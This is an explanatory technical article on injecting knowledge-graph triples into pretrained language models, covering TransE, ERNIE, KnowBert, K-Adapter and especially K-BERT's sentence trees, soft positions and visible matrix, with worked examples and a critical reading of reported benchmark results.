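# Injecting knowledge-graph triples into pretrained language models: K-BERT, KEPLER, CoLAKE and their effect on factual reasoning

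## What are knowledge graphs and BERT-style models, and why combine them?

Knowledge injection means putting the content of a knowledge graph, a structured collection of facts, into a language model. The facts can be added to the text the model reads, to its layers or to its training. Work on the idea grew quickly after Google published the language model BERT in 2018. K-BERT and KEPLER, both from 2019, and CoLAKE, from 2020, are three of the resulting designs. They start from models with little more than 100 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. All three were meant to make models handle facts better, especially in relation extraction, the task of naming the relation that a sentence states between two marked entities.

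### Triples and knowledge graphs

A triple is one fact written as a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, for example (Tim Cook, CEO of, Apple). The order matters, since Apple is not the CEO of Tim Cook. A knowledge graph is a collection of triples, with entities as nodes and relations as labelled edges. Adding (Apple, headquarters in, Cupertino) to the first triple gives a graph with three nodes and two edges.

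The main example is Wikidata, the public graph that accompanies Wikipedia. Its entry for the video game Super Mario Land has the identifier Q647249 and gives Nintendo as the publisher. Most knowledge-injection models draw on Wikidata, according to the survey *Knowledge Enhanced Pretrained Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2021). For *KEPLER*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a subset called Wikidata5M from the July 2019 version. It has 4,594,485 entities, 822 relations and 20,624,575 triples, and each entity comes with a description from its Wikipedia page. Other graphs hold common sense, such as (having no food, CauseDesire, go to a store), instead of encyclopedia facts, such as (China, capital, Beijing). Both examples are from *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhen, Shang and colleagues, 2022).

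In real knowledge graphs, some relations link an entity to a date or number instead of another entity, one entity can have many names, and many true triples are missing.

Before a program can use a knowledge graph's facts about something in a sentence, it usually has to match the name in the text to an entry in the graph, such as "Super Mario Land" to Q647249 in Wikidata. This step is called entity linking. Logan and colleagues (2019), in *Barack's Wife Hillary*, linked several hundred Wikipedia articles to Wikidata, starting with the links that Wikipedia's editors had placed. Editors link an entity only at its first mention, so the researchers used automatic tools to find later mentions and pronouns. Such tools make mistakes, and a wrong link gives the model facts about the wrong entity.

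### TransE: a graph as vectors

Neural networks compute with vectors, so many designs first turn the graph into entity embeddings, where each embedding is a vector that stands for one entity. The classic method is TransE, from Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013), in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. It assigns one vector to every entity and one to every relation, and treats the relation as a movement from head to tail. If the triple (h, r, t) is true, h + r should land near t. The score is the distance

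d(h + r, t) = ‖h + r − t‖

and a smaller distance means a more plausible triple. One can measure it with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate, or with the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance.

If h = (1, 0) and r = (0, 2), then h + r = (1, 2). The L1 distance from h + r to the correct tail t = (1, 2) is |1 − 1| + |2 − 2| = 0. The distance to a wrong tail at (3, 1) is |1 − 3| + |2 − 1| = 3.

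The vectors start out random, and training has to find good ones. For each true triple the procedure makes a corrupted one, (h′, r, t′), by replacing either the head or the tail with a random entity. It then reduces the loss

max(0, γ + d(h + r, t) − d(h′ + r, t′))

where γ is a margin. With γ = 1, the wrong tail at (3, 1) gives max(0, 1 + 0 − 3) = 0, and nothing changes. A wrong tail at (1, 1.5) lies only 0.5 away from h + r. The loss is then 0.5, and the next step moves the vectors so as to widen the gap. Real training also holds every entity vector at length 1, a rule that the toy vectors ignore. Without it the loss could shrink just because the vectors grew.

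TransE worked well for such a simple method. On a sample of Freebase with one million entities, it ranked the right entity among the top ten candidates in 34% of tests, against 17.5% for the next best method. One limitation of its geometry is that if a person has five children, the vectors of all five must lie near the same point, h + r. Bordes and colleagues also reported that TransE fell short of the best methods on a small dataset of kinship relations. And an entity that joins the graph after training has no vector.

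### BERT and its training

BERT is an encoder, a model that turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector that depends on its context. The vector for "Apple" in "Apple hired Tim Cook" therefore differs from the one in "Apple pie needs cinnamon". BERT does this through self-attention, in which each token's vector takes in information from the other tokens, to its left and right, in every layer. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a base version with 12 layers and 110 million parameters and a large one with 24 layers and 340 million.

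BERT was trained mainly by masked language modelling, which means predicting hidden tokens in a text from the rest. Given "Paris is the capital of ___", the model should assign a high probability to "France". The procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random, then replaces 80% of those with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. This mixture reduces the mismatch between training and later use, where the mask symbol doesn't appear. The training text was English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). The procedure doesn't single out facts, so the model learns a fact only to the extent that it helps predict hidden words.

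Fine-tuning follows pretraining and trains the model further on labelled examples of one task. For relation extraction, these might be sentences in which annotators have marked two entities and named the relation between them. Fine-tuning changes all the parameters, but Devlin and colleagues report that it takes an hour or less on one of Google's cloud processors for any result in their paper. KEPLER and CoLAKE start from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with the same basic architecture and much more training text.

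### Why text alone seemed insufficient in 2019

Researchers often complained that models learn rare facts poorly from text, while a graph holds them explicitly. *K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that a model can learn that paracetamol treats colds only if the two words occur together many times in its training text. A graph needs one triple to record this fact, and a person can inspect and correct that triple. *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2019), which introduced KnowBert, adds that the relevant words may be far apart in a text.

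A somewhat different argument is that the graph helps a model understand text rather than recall facts. *ERNIE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence saying that Bob Dylan wrote "Blowin' in the Wind" in 1962 and *Chronicles: Volume One* in 2004. The grammar is the same for both works, so a reader must know that the first is a song and the second a book to tell that Dylan is the composer of one and the author of the other. The graph supplies this information, which the sentence leaves out.

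The evidence that language models were bad at facts was weaker than later papers suggest. Several of them cite Logan and colleagues, whose most striking example is a model that rated "PlayStation" more likely than "Game Boy" in a sentence about Super Mario Land, although that exact sentence was in its training data. The model was a recurrent network, an older and less capable design than BERT, trained on about two million tokens. However, the same paper reports that its own graph-based model beat even very large language models at completing factual sentences.

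Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) found in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* that BERT could already recall a good deal of factual knowledge without a graph or fine-tuning. When questions were rewritten as sentences with a gap, the right word was among the ten best guesses of BERT's large version 57.1% of the time, against 63.5% for a supervised system built for the purpose. BERT did very badly on relations where each side can have several correct partners. Wang and colleagues cite this paper to support the claim that pretrained models capture facts poorly, but that is at best half of what it found. BERT had gaps but already knew some facts, so an injected triple may well repeat something the model had learned from text.

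### Where the knowledge can enter

Colon-Hernandez, Havasi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge*, sort the methods by whether they change a model's input, its architecture or its output, and the output group includes changes to the training loss. It helps to keep added modules apart as a fourth place. Suppose the sentence is about Tim Cook and the fact is that he runs Apple:

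- In the input text, a program writes the words of the triple into the sentence next to "Tim Cook".
- In the hidden layers, the model mixes an entity embedding for Tim Cook into the vectors of those two words.
- In the training objective, an extra loss term rewards vectors that fit the triple.
- In added modules, small new networks beside the original model learn from the facts, while the original parameters stay fixed.

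*K-ADAPTER* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) uses the last approach. Many designs, including *CoLAKE* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2020), inject knowledge in two places.

| Model | Starts from | Where knowledge enters | Source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | BERT | Hidden layers, plus an added training objective | Wikidata |
| KnowBert | BERT | Hidden layers, through a built-in entity linker | Wikipedia, WordNet |
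| K-Adapter | RoBERTa | Added modules | Wikidata facts matched to Wikipedia text; grammatical analyses |
| K-BERT | BERT | Input text, with changed positions and attention | Three Chinese graphs, one of them medical |
| KEPLER | RoBERTa | Training objective only | Wikidata5M |
| CoLAKE | RoBERTa | Input, with changed attention, plus an extended masking objective | Wikidata5M |

ERNIE in this table is the model from Tsinghua University. Baidu released an unrelated one under the same name in the same spring.

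K-BERT uses triples only during fine-tuning and inference, so the graph must be available whenever the model runs. KEPLER keeps only its encoder after training, so it no longer needs the graph and runs as fast as RoBERTa. TransE entity embeddings and BERT's word vectors are trained separately, so a direction in one space has no meaning in the other, and the model has to learn to map between them. Zhen and colleagues add that the entity embeddings need retraining whenever the graph changes.

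### Tests and measures

Papers in this literature often use two relation extraction datasets, TACRED and FewRel. TACRED has 106,264 sentences and 42 relation labels. FewRel has 70,000 sentences and 100 relations, drawn from Wikipedia text and Wikidata facts, the same material that most of these models train on. FewRel tests learning from few examples, in the N-way K-shot setting. In a 5-way 1-shot round, the model sees one example sentence for each of five relations that were absent from its training, then must assign a new sentence to one of them. Zhang and colleagues rearranged FewRel into an ordinary classification task, and Sun and colleagues followed them, so FewRel scores in different papers do not always come from the same task.

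Open Entity is a test of entity typing, in which the model classifies a name in a sentence by the kind of thing it refers to, such as a person or a place. The ERNIE and KEPLER papers report six types in it, while the CoLAKE paper reports nine.

LAMA, a benchmark from Petroni and colleagues, consists of facts written as sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model fills the gap without fine-tuning, and every answer is a single token. GLUE is a collection of general language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It requires little factual knowledge, and researchers use it to check that injection has not damaged the model's general language ability.

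The usual measures for classification are precision, recall and F1. Precision (P) is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the true cases that it finds. If 100 sentences state a relation and the model labels 80 sentences as stating it, 60 of them correctly, precision is 60/80 = 75% and recall is 60/100 = 60%. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), which is 66.7% here, and is high only if both precision and recall are high.

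Any such score needs a baseline for comparison. A continued-training baseline, which is the same starting model trained further on the same text without the knowledge graph, is fairer than plain BERT or RoBERTa. Most injected models have also had extra training on text, which may help or harm by itself. Wang and colleagues trained a baseline of this kind for KEPLER and call it "Our RoBERTa".

Ranking measures are used to score link prediction, the task of completing a triple such as (Super Mario Land, publisher, ?). The model ranks all candidate entities, and the score depends on the rank of the correct one. HITS@k is the share of tests in which the correct entity ranks in the top k. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the rank. If the correct entity ranks 1st, 4th and 20th in three tests, HITS@10 is 2/3 and MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 ≈ 0.43. LAMA's precision at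 k works like HITS@k, but the candidates are words.

Link prediction is transductive if all the test entities occurred in training, and inductive if they are new. Plain TransE can only do transductive prediction. In Wikidata5M, the inductive test has 7,475 entities to rank, while the transductive test has about 4.6 million. Inductive scores are therefore higher even though the task is harder, and Wang and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two settings.

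## How do ERNIE, KnowBert and K-Adapter add knowledge to a pretrained model?

ERNIE and KnowBert both mix entity embeddings into BERT's hidden layers, and differ mainly in how they find the entities. K-Adapter trains an extra network beside RoBERTa on sentences that state known facts, and uses no entity embeddings. Researchers later used all three to test what injection achieves.

### ERNIE

The papers on KnowBert, K-Adapter, KEPLER and CoLAKE all compare their models with the ERNIE from Tsinghua University, not Baidu's model of the same name. In *ERNIE: Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration* (2019), Yu Sun and colleagues at Baidu hid whole names and phrases in the training text for the model to predict, because a model can guess "Potter" from "Harry" if only "Potter" is hidden. Their model uses no entity embeddings. Baidu still uses the name for its large language models,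 such as the one in TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

Tsinghua's ERNIE needs an entity linker before it can process a sentence. For the task datasets, Zhang and colleagues used TAGME, an existing tool that matches phrases in short texts to Wikipedia entries. Each linked entity then gets its TransE embedding, a vector of 100 numbers. The researchers first trained these embeddings on about 5 million entities and 24 million triples from Wikidata, then kept them fixed while training ERNIE.

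The sentence first passes through six ordinary BERT layers, which handle only text. Six fusion layers follow. In each of them the token vectors attend to each other and, separately, the entity vectors attend to each other. The layer then merges every linked token with its entity. If w is the token's vector after attention and e is the entity's, the merging works like this:

h = σ(A w + B e + b)

w′ = σ(C h + c)

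e′ = σ(D h + d)

A to D are learned matrices, b, c and d are learned vectors, and σ is a non-linear function. A and B bring the token vector (768 numbers) and the entity vector (100 numbers) to the same length so that the layer can add them. The result h mixes both kinds of information, and the other two lines turn it back into a token vector and an entity vector for the next layer. A token without an entity goes through the same steps but without the term B e.

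ERNIE attaches an entity only to the first token of its name. In "Bob Dylan", the singer's embedding goes to "Bob", and "Dylan" can receive the information through self-attention in the next layer.

The text layers start from BERT's parameters, while the parts that handle entities start from random values, so the model has to learn how to use the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues trained it on English Wikipedia with BERT's two original objectives, masked language modelling and judging whether one passage follows another, and added a third, predicting which entity belongs to a token. For this third objective, the procedure hides the entity in 15% of the links between a token and an entity, replaces it with a random one in another 5%, and leaves the rest unchanged. Hiding an entity simulates a name the linker missed, and replacing it simulates a name linked to the wrong entity.

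Scoring all 5 million entities would be slow, so ERNIE's alignment task scores only the entities in the same input. The researchers dropped sentences with fewer than three entities, but the task may still offer very few candidates. It also doesn't train ERNIE to predict relations, so anything ERNIE learns about triples has to come from the TransE embeddings. On the rearranged FewRel task, ERNIE lost most of its gain over BERT when the researchers removed either the entity input or the alignment task.

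Zhang and colleagues report that ERNIE has 114 million parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT. The ERNIE figure can't include the table of entity embeddings, which has 5 million vectors of 100 numbers each, or about 500 million numbers.

### KnowBert

KnowBert builds most of the linker into the model. Peters and colleagues made one version with Wikipedia entities, one with WordNet (a database of English word meanings and the relations between them) and one with both. The Wikipedia version inserts a new component between layers 10 and 11 of BERT's 12 layers. Suppose the text contains the name "Prince":

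1. A fixed dictionary outside the network proposes up to 30 candidates for the name, such as the musician and the royal title, each with a prior probability. It proposes too many names on purpose, and an extra "no entity" candidate lets the model reject false ones.
2. The component shrinks the token vectors to the length of the entity embeddings, 300 numbers, and pools the tokens of each name into one vector, s. These name vectors attend to each other, so that other names in the text can help to settle what "Prince" means.
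3. A small network scores each candidate. Its inputs are the prior probability and the dot product of s with the candidate's embedding, which is large if the two vectors point the same way.
4. The component drops candidates that score below a threshold and turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1. It then averages the embeddings with these weights and adds the result to s.
5. Every token in the text attends to all the updated name vectors. The component stretches the outcome back to 768 numbers and adds it to the token's original vector, and BERT's last two layers run as usual.

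The weights in step 4 come from the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If the musician scores 2 and the title scores 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. KnowBert then adds the weighted average of both embeddings, whereas ERNIE would receive only the entity that its linker picked.

KnowBert is trained in stages. The entity embeddings are learned first and then stay fixed, even during fine-tuning. Next, the entity linker is trained alone on a dataset in which annotators linked names to entities. Finally, the whole network except the entity embeddings is trained on both ordinary text and linking examples. When a word such as "Prince" is masked in the text, the list of candidate entities would reveal it, so the candidates are usually masked too.

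KnowBert may not belong with the graph-based models, because its Wikipedia version builds its entity embeddings from the text of Wikipedia pages, without triples. Peters and colleagues tried embeddings made from Wikidata's relations in early experiments and saw no improvement. Only the WordNet embeddings use a graph, through a method called TuckER, and they also include word definitions. Later papers have overlooked this difference. In the KEPLER paper, Wang and colleagues tested the Wikipedia version and suggested that TuckER might explain its weak results on FewRel, but that version doesn't use TuckER. If the Wikipedia version beats BERT, that is little evidence for the value of triples.

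KnowBert's built-in linker is decent but trails a specialised system of its time, with F1 scores of 80.2 and 74.4 on two test sets against 86.6 and 82.6. Peters and colleagues attribute the gap to the tests, which count only names, while KnowBert's dictionary also proposes common nouns. Colon-Hernandez and colleagues raise separate concerns that the knowledge enters so late that the earlier layers may process the text without it, and that training the whole network afterwards may erase some of what BERT had learned.

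### K-Adapter

K-Adapter addresses this problem of forgetting. If each new kind of knowledge changes all the parameters, it may overwrite what the model learned before. Wang and colleagues therefore froze RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, and trained a separate network of about 42 million parameters, called an adapter, alongside it.

The adapter has three blocks, which take input from the start, middle and end of RoBERTa. Each block combines RoBERTa's vectors at that point with the previous block's output and passes them through two small transformer layers. The blocks' outputs are not fed back into RoBERTa. The model concatenates RoBERTa's final vectors with the adapter's, and the prediction layer uses both.

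K-Adapter trains its factual adapter on 5.5 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, which an earlier project had automatically matched with Wikidata triples. The sentences cover 430 relations. Given "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" and the two names, the adapter has to identify the relation as place of birth. A second adapter learns grammar by predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on. The two adapters train independently, so adding one can't damage the other.

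Wang and colleagues freeze RoBERTa while they train K-Adapter's adapters, then freeze the adapters and train RoBERTa during fine-tuning. RoBERTa's weights in the finished model therefore differ from the original ones, although the method's name and usual description suggest that they stay the same.

Wang and colleagues trained the adapter on relation extraction and later tested the model on the same kind of task. The sentence usually states the fact, so the adapter can identify the relation from the text without storing the fact. Better scores afterwards could reflect millions of training examples as much as new knowledge. The researchers did check that extra parameters alone don't explain the gains. An adapter without this training left RoBERTa's results on entity typing about the same.

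In *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022) describe ERNIE as adding knowledge entity by entity and K-Adapter as adding it triple by triple. They estimate that each model absorbed less than 30% of the triples.

### Linking errors and running time

| | ERNIE | KnowBert (Wikipedia version) | K-Adapter (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained during injection | Whole network | New component, then whole network | Adapter |
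| Fixed during injection | TransE embeddings | Entity embeddings, candidate dictionary | RoBERTa |
| Needed at inference, besides the network | Linker, entity embeddings | Candidate dictionary, entity embeddings | Nothing |
| Effect of a linking error | Wrong embedding enters the token vector | Wrong candidate gets too much weight | None at inference; wrong labels in training |

If the entity linker misses a name, ERNIE treats the tokens as ordinary text, which does little harm, but a wrong link is worse. ERNIE's training includes wrong links, but they point to random entities, which are probably easier to spot than a real linker's typical mistake of choosing another person with the same name. KnowBert can give weight to several candidate entities, and it uses the rest of the text to score them. However, it can't recover the right entity if the dictionary doesn't list it as a candidate. K-Adapter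 needs no links at inference, but errors in the automatic matching of sentences and triples would have taught it some wrong relations.

Linking also takes time. For the KEPLER paper, Wang and colleagues rebuilt ERNIE and KnowBert on RoBERTa and timed one pass over the TACRED training set on a single GPU. They didn't time K-Adapter.

| Model | Entity linking | Fine-tuning | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
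| ERNIE | 780 s | 730 s | 194 s |
| KnowBert | 190 s | 677 s | 235 s |
| KEPLER | 0 s | 508 s | 152 s |

With linking included, a pass of fine-tuning took about three times as long for ERNIE as for KEPLER, and 1.7 times as long for KnowBert. The linking times are not quite comparable, because KnowBert's 190 seconds cover only the search for candidates. KnowBert chooses among them inside the network, so that time is counted in the other two columns. ERNIE's linker took about 11 milliseconds for each of the 68,124 training sentences. Saved links can be reused in later passes, but every new sentence has to be linked.

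Even without the linking, fine-tuning took 44% longer for ERNIE and 33% longer for KnowBert than for KEPLER. In the original papers, Zhang and colleagues expected ERNIE's method to have little effect on speed, and Peters and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 8% for the Wikipedia version of KnowBert, on different hardware and with shorter inputs.

### Objections to fixed entity embeddings

The KEPLER and CoLAKE papers argue for their own designs by criticizing ERNIE and KnowBert for training entity embeddings separately from word vectors. ERNIE and KnowBert learn to map between the two, but they can't adjust the entity embeddings in response to the text.

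Sun and colleagues, who built CoLAKE, add that one fixed vector per entity is not enough. A sentence about Harry Potter's enemies needs the triple (Harry Potter, enemy of, Lord Voldemort), while one about his family needs (Harry Potter, mother, Lily Potter). ERNIE starts from the same 100 numbers in both cases, which must summarise everything in the graph about Harry Potter. ERNIE updates this vector by attending to the other entities in the sentence, but it can't retrieve the relevant triple from the graph. Sun and colleagues also object that every change to the graph requires retraining.

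KEPLER also criticizes the use of an entity linker, because the linker's mistakes carry over into the model and running it takes time. The timings support the point about speed. The point about mistakes applies equally to CoLAKE, which also relies on TAGME to find the entities in task datasets.

Neither KEPLER nor CoLAKE tests these design arguments one at a time. Both differ from ERNIE in several ways, so a better score for either doesn't show which weakness mattered. K-Adapter avoids most of the objections, since it has neither entity embeddings nor a linker at inference. But adding a new triple to it still requires finding sentences that state the fact and training an adapter on them.

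## How does K-BERT insert triples into a sentence?

Instead of using entity embeddings, K-BERT writes facts into the sentence as words, which BERT processes with its existing word vectors. Liu and colleagues chose this design because separately trained entity embeddings don't match the word vectors, and because the embedding table for a graph with millions of entities can exceed a GPU's memory. K-BERT has the same parameters as BERT, so it can load them from an existing BERT model. Extra words in the middle of a sentence break it up, and most of the method deals with this problem.

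### Building the sentence tree

The paper's example is "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now". K-BERT finds the entity names in the sentence, "Tim Cook" and "Beijing", and looks up triples that have them as heads:

- (Tim Cook, CEO, Apple)
- (Beijing, capital, China)
- (Beijing, is a, City)

K-BERT then attaches each triple as a branch to the matching entity name in the sentence. The branch contains only the relation and the tail, since the head is already in the sentence. The result is a tree with the original sentence as its trunk, one branch on "Tim Cook" and two on "Beijing".

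Branches are only one triple deep. If the graph also contains (Apple, headquarters in, Cupertino), K-BERT doesn't attach that fact to "Apple", because "Apple" is part of a branch. It would attach the fact only if the original sentence mentioned Apple.

K-BERT looks up entities by name and has no step for deciding which entity a name refers to. If a singer and a town share a name, it can insert facts about both into the sentence. ERNIE and KnowBert use entity linking, which is meant to select the right entity.

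### Soft positions

BERT takes a sequence of tokens as input, so K-BERT has to flatten the tree. It inserts each branch directly after the name it belongs to. The example becomes "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a City now", which no longer reads as a sentence. "Apple" now comes right before the first "is", although Tim Cook is the subject of that verb.

BERT gets word order only from position embeddings, which are vectors that it adds to the tokens according to their place in the text. K-BERT can therefore restore the order by changing the position numbers and leaving the tokens where they are. Liu and colleagues call a token's place in the flattened sequence its hard position and its place in the tree its soft position. BERT's position embeddings use the soft position. The table counts "is a" as a single token, and "start" stands for the special token that BERT puts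 in front of every text.

| Token | Hard position | Soft position |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 |
| Tim | 1 | 1 |
| Cook | 2 | 2 |
| CEO | 3 | 3 |
| Apple | 4 | 4 |
| is | 5 | 3 |
| visiting | 6 | 4 |
| Beijing | 7 | 5 |
| capital | 8 | 6 |
| China | 9 | 7 |
| is a | 10 | 6 |
| City | 11 | 7 |
| now | 12 | 6 |

Every word of the original sentence keeps the position number it would have without the triples. "Is" stays at position 3, right after "Cook", and "now" stays at 6. But "CEO" also has position 3, and "capital" and "is a" share position 6 with "now". By position number, both "is" and "CEO" correctly follow "Cook", but they also look like neighbours, although they are unrelated.

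### The visible matrix

K-BERT resolves these conflicts by restricting which tokens can attend to each other. The words of the original sentence all attend to one another, as in BERT. The words of a branch attend only to each other and to the name that the branch belongs to. K-BERT stores this rule in a table with one row and one column per token, the visible matrix M. An entry is 0 if the two tokens may attend to each other and −∞ if they may not. Here is part of it for the example:

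| | start | Cook | Apple | Beijing | China | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Cook | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Apple | −∞ | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Beijing | 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| City | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | −∞ | 0 |

"Apple" and "China" can't attend to each other because "China" relates to Beijing, not Apple. "China" and "City" both describe Beijing, but they can't attend to each other either because they are on different branches.

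The matrix enters the self-attention of every layer:

S = softmax((Q Kᵀ + M) / √d)

h′ = S V

The layer computes the matrices Q, K and V from the current token vectors with learned weights. Each entry of Q Kᵀ is a score for how strongly one token should attend to another. The vectors in Q and K have dimension d. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, and each token's new vector in h′ is the weighted sum of the rows of V. Plain BERT uses the same formula without M.

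Suppose the start token's scaled scores are 2 for "Cook", 1 for "is" and 3 for "Apple", and ignore the other tokens. Without the matrix, the weights would be about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so the injected word, "Apple", would get the most weight. Adding −∞ to the score for "Apple" makes its exponential 0. The weights for "Cook" and "is" are then about 0.73 and 0.27, as if "Apple" weren't there.

BERT classifies a text from the vector of the start token. "Apple" can still influence this vector over two layers. In one layer, "Cook" attends to "Apple" and takes in some of its information, and in the next, the start token attends to "Cook". Liu and colleagues intend this influence to be indirect, so that the fact enriches the model's representation of Tim Cook without acting directly on the meaning of the whole sentence.

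The same detour weakens the separation between branches. Liu and colleagues write that "China" should not affect the representation of "Apple", but information from "China" reaches "Beijing" in one layer, "Cook" in the next and "Apple" in the third. *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) uses the same kind of mask on graphs and describes its effect as propagation of one hop per layer. No two tokens in K-BERT are more than three hops apart, so its 12 layers are more than enough for information to pass between any two of them. The matrix makes the influence of unrelated facts indirect, and probably weaker, but doesn't prevent it.

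### Knowledge noise

Liu and colleagues introduced soft positions and the visible matrix to reduce what they call knowledge noise, in which too many added facts can divert a sentence from its correct meaning. In the example, knowing that Beijing is a city seems unlikely to help. A real graph may hold dozens of such facts about Beijing, and each one adds words that compete with the original sentence for attention.

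The two devices control where the added words act but don't select the facts. Bhana and van Zyl (2022) point out in *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning* that K-BERT injects the first few matches it finds, whatever the sentence is about. Liu and colleagues themselves list filtering out unimportant triples as future work.

Inserted triples also lengthen the input. The example grows from 7 tokens to 13, and K-BERT cuts off any input beyond a fixed maximum length. Bhana and van Zyl warn that in a long text the triples can push out part of the original wording, so the model may lose a relevant sentence to an irrelevant fact. The visible matrix grows with the square of the input length, so an input of 256 tokens needs 65,536 entries. Bhana and van Zyl also had to adapt the method, which works on single Chinese characters, to English names of several words. Their automatic injection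 brought no significant gain over BERT.

### Why pretraining leaves the graph out

K-BERT uses the same pretraining as BERT and adds the graph only afterwards. Liu and colleagues explain that because a graph links the names of related entities, pretraining with it would make their word vectors very close or even equal, and the model would lose the difference in meaning. If "Tim Cook" and "Apple" had nearly the same vector, the model could hardly tell the man from the company. Liu and colleagues report no experiment that tests this.

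Adding triples only after pretraining has practical advantages. Users can start from a published BERT model and skip pretraining, which Liu and colleagues consider too expensive for most of them. A change to an entity's triples in the graph also takes effect the next time the model processes a sentence that names the entity. The drawback is that K-BERT has to learn to use injected words during fine-tuning, from the labelled examples of a single task, and has to learn this again for each new task.

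A recent encoder suggests that the worry about pretraining was too general. Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *GraphMERT*, also hang the tails of triples on the words of a sentence, but they hide some of these tails during pretraining and train the model to predict them. Their model has learned parameters for each relation, which gives it a way to represent a link other than making the two names alike. It also replaces the strict yes or no of K-BERT's matrix with a gradual decline. It multiplies each attention weight by

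λ^GELU(√s − p)

where s is the number of steps between two tokens in the graph, λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, p is learned, and GELU is a function that is 0 at 0 and close to its input for larger values. With λ = 0.6 and p = 1, tokens one step apart keep their full weight, tokens four steps apart keep about 65% and tokens nine steps apart about 37%.

GraphMERT has a different purpose, which is to extract new triples from text. With 80 million parameters, it produced a graph from diabetes papers that scored 69.8% for factual accuracy, compared with 40.2% for the graph from a general language model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining on triples evidently didn't make the model unfit for this task. Belova and colleagues didn't test whether the model's representations of related names became more similar.

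### Results on twelve Chinese tasks

Liu and colleagues tested K-BERT in 2019 on twelve Chinese tasks, eight general and four from finance, law and medicine. They used three graphs:

- CN-DBpedia is an encyclopedic graph with 5.17 million triples after cleaning.
- HowNet breaks the meanings of Chinese words into basic units, and has 52,576 triples.
- MedicalKG, which the researchers built themselves, sorts medical terms into symptoms, diseases, body parts and treatments, and has 13,864 triples.

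They also used two versions of BERT. Google had trained one on Chinese Wikipedia, and the researchers trained the other on Wikipedia and a large collection of questions and answers from the web. The table gives test scores with CN-DBpedia as the graph, except for medical entity recognition, which uses MedicalKG. Entity recognition means finding names in a text, such as those of people, places or diseases.

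| Task | Measure | Google's BERT | Same with graph | Authors' BERT | Same with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, book reviews | Accuracy | 87.5 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Sentiment, hotel reviews | Accuracy | 94.3 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Sentiment, shopping reviews | Accuracy | 96.3 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 97.0 |
| Sentiment, Weibo posts | Accuracy | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Inference between sentences (XNLI) | Accuracy | 75.4 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
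| Matching questions (LCQMC) | Accuracy | 86.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 86.9 |
| Finding answers in a document | MRR | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| General entity recognition (MSRA) | F1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 95.6 |
| Financial question answering | F1 | 83.9 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| Legal question answering | F1 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| Financial entity recognition | F1 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
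| Medical entity recognition | F1 | 92.5 | 94.2 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the graph has no significant effect on sentiment analysis, because emotional words are enough to judge sentiment. On hotel reviews, the score rises by 1.0 point, or 1.3 with HowNet, but the gain almost disappears with their own BERT, which was trained on more text. The extra text therefore gave about the same improvement as the graph.

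This pattern extends well beyond sentiment tasks. With Google's BERT, most tasks gain something from the graph. With the BERT that Liu and colleagues trained on extra text, the three entity recognition tasks still gain 1.0 to 1.5 points, while the changes on the other nine range from −0.4 to +0.6. In legal question answering, for example, the extra text alone raises BERT from 86.4 to 87.2, and the graph then adds only 0.4, compared with 1.1 without the extra text. This may be because the extra text consists of questions and answers. Liu and colleagues support their claim that extra text helps less than a graph with the example of MSRA, the task where the graph helps most.

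The choice of graph matters too. On XNLI, HowNet raised the score of the K-BERT paper's own BERT from 76.3 to 77.0, while CN-DBpedia lowered it. In medical entity recognition with Google's BERT, the small MedicalKG scored 94.2, against 93.8 for CN-DBpedia, which has over 300 times as many triples. MedicalKG sorts medical terms by type, so it is close to a dictionary for this task. The lookup may also help with entity recognition whatever the triples contain, because a string that has an entry in the graph is more likely to be a name.

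The paper gives a single score for each setting, so it's unclear how much of a small gain is chance. Liu and colleagues list a second set of scores on their code page, with instructions that use Google's BERT. In that set, K-BERT with CN-DBpedia reaches 77.4 on XNLI, which is 1.4 points higher than in the paper. That difference is more than twice the published gain over BERT. The entity recognition scores are closer to the paper's, at 95.6 for MSRA and 94.4 for medicine with MedicalKG.

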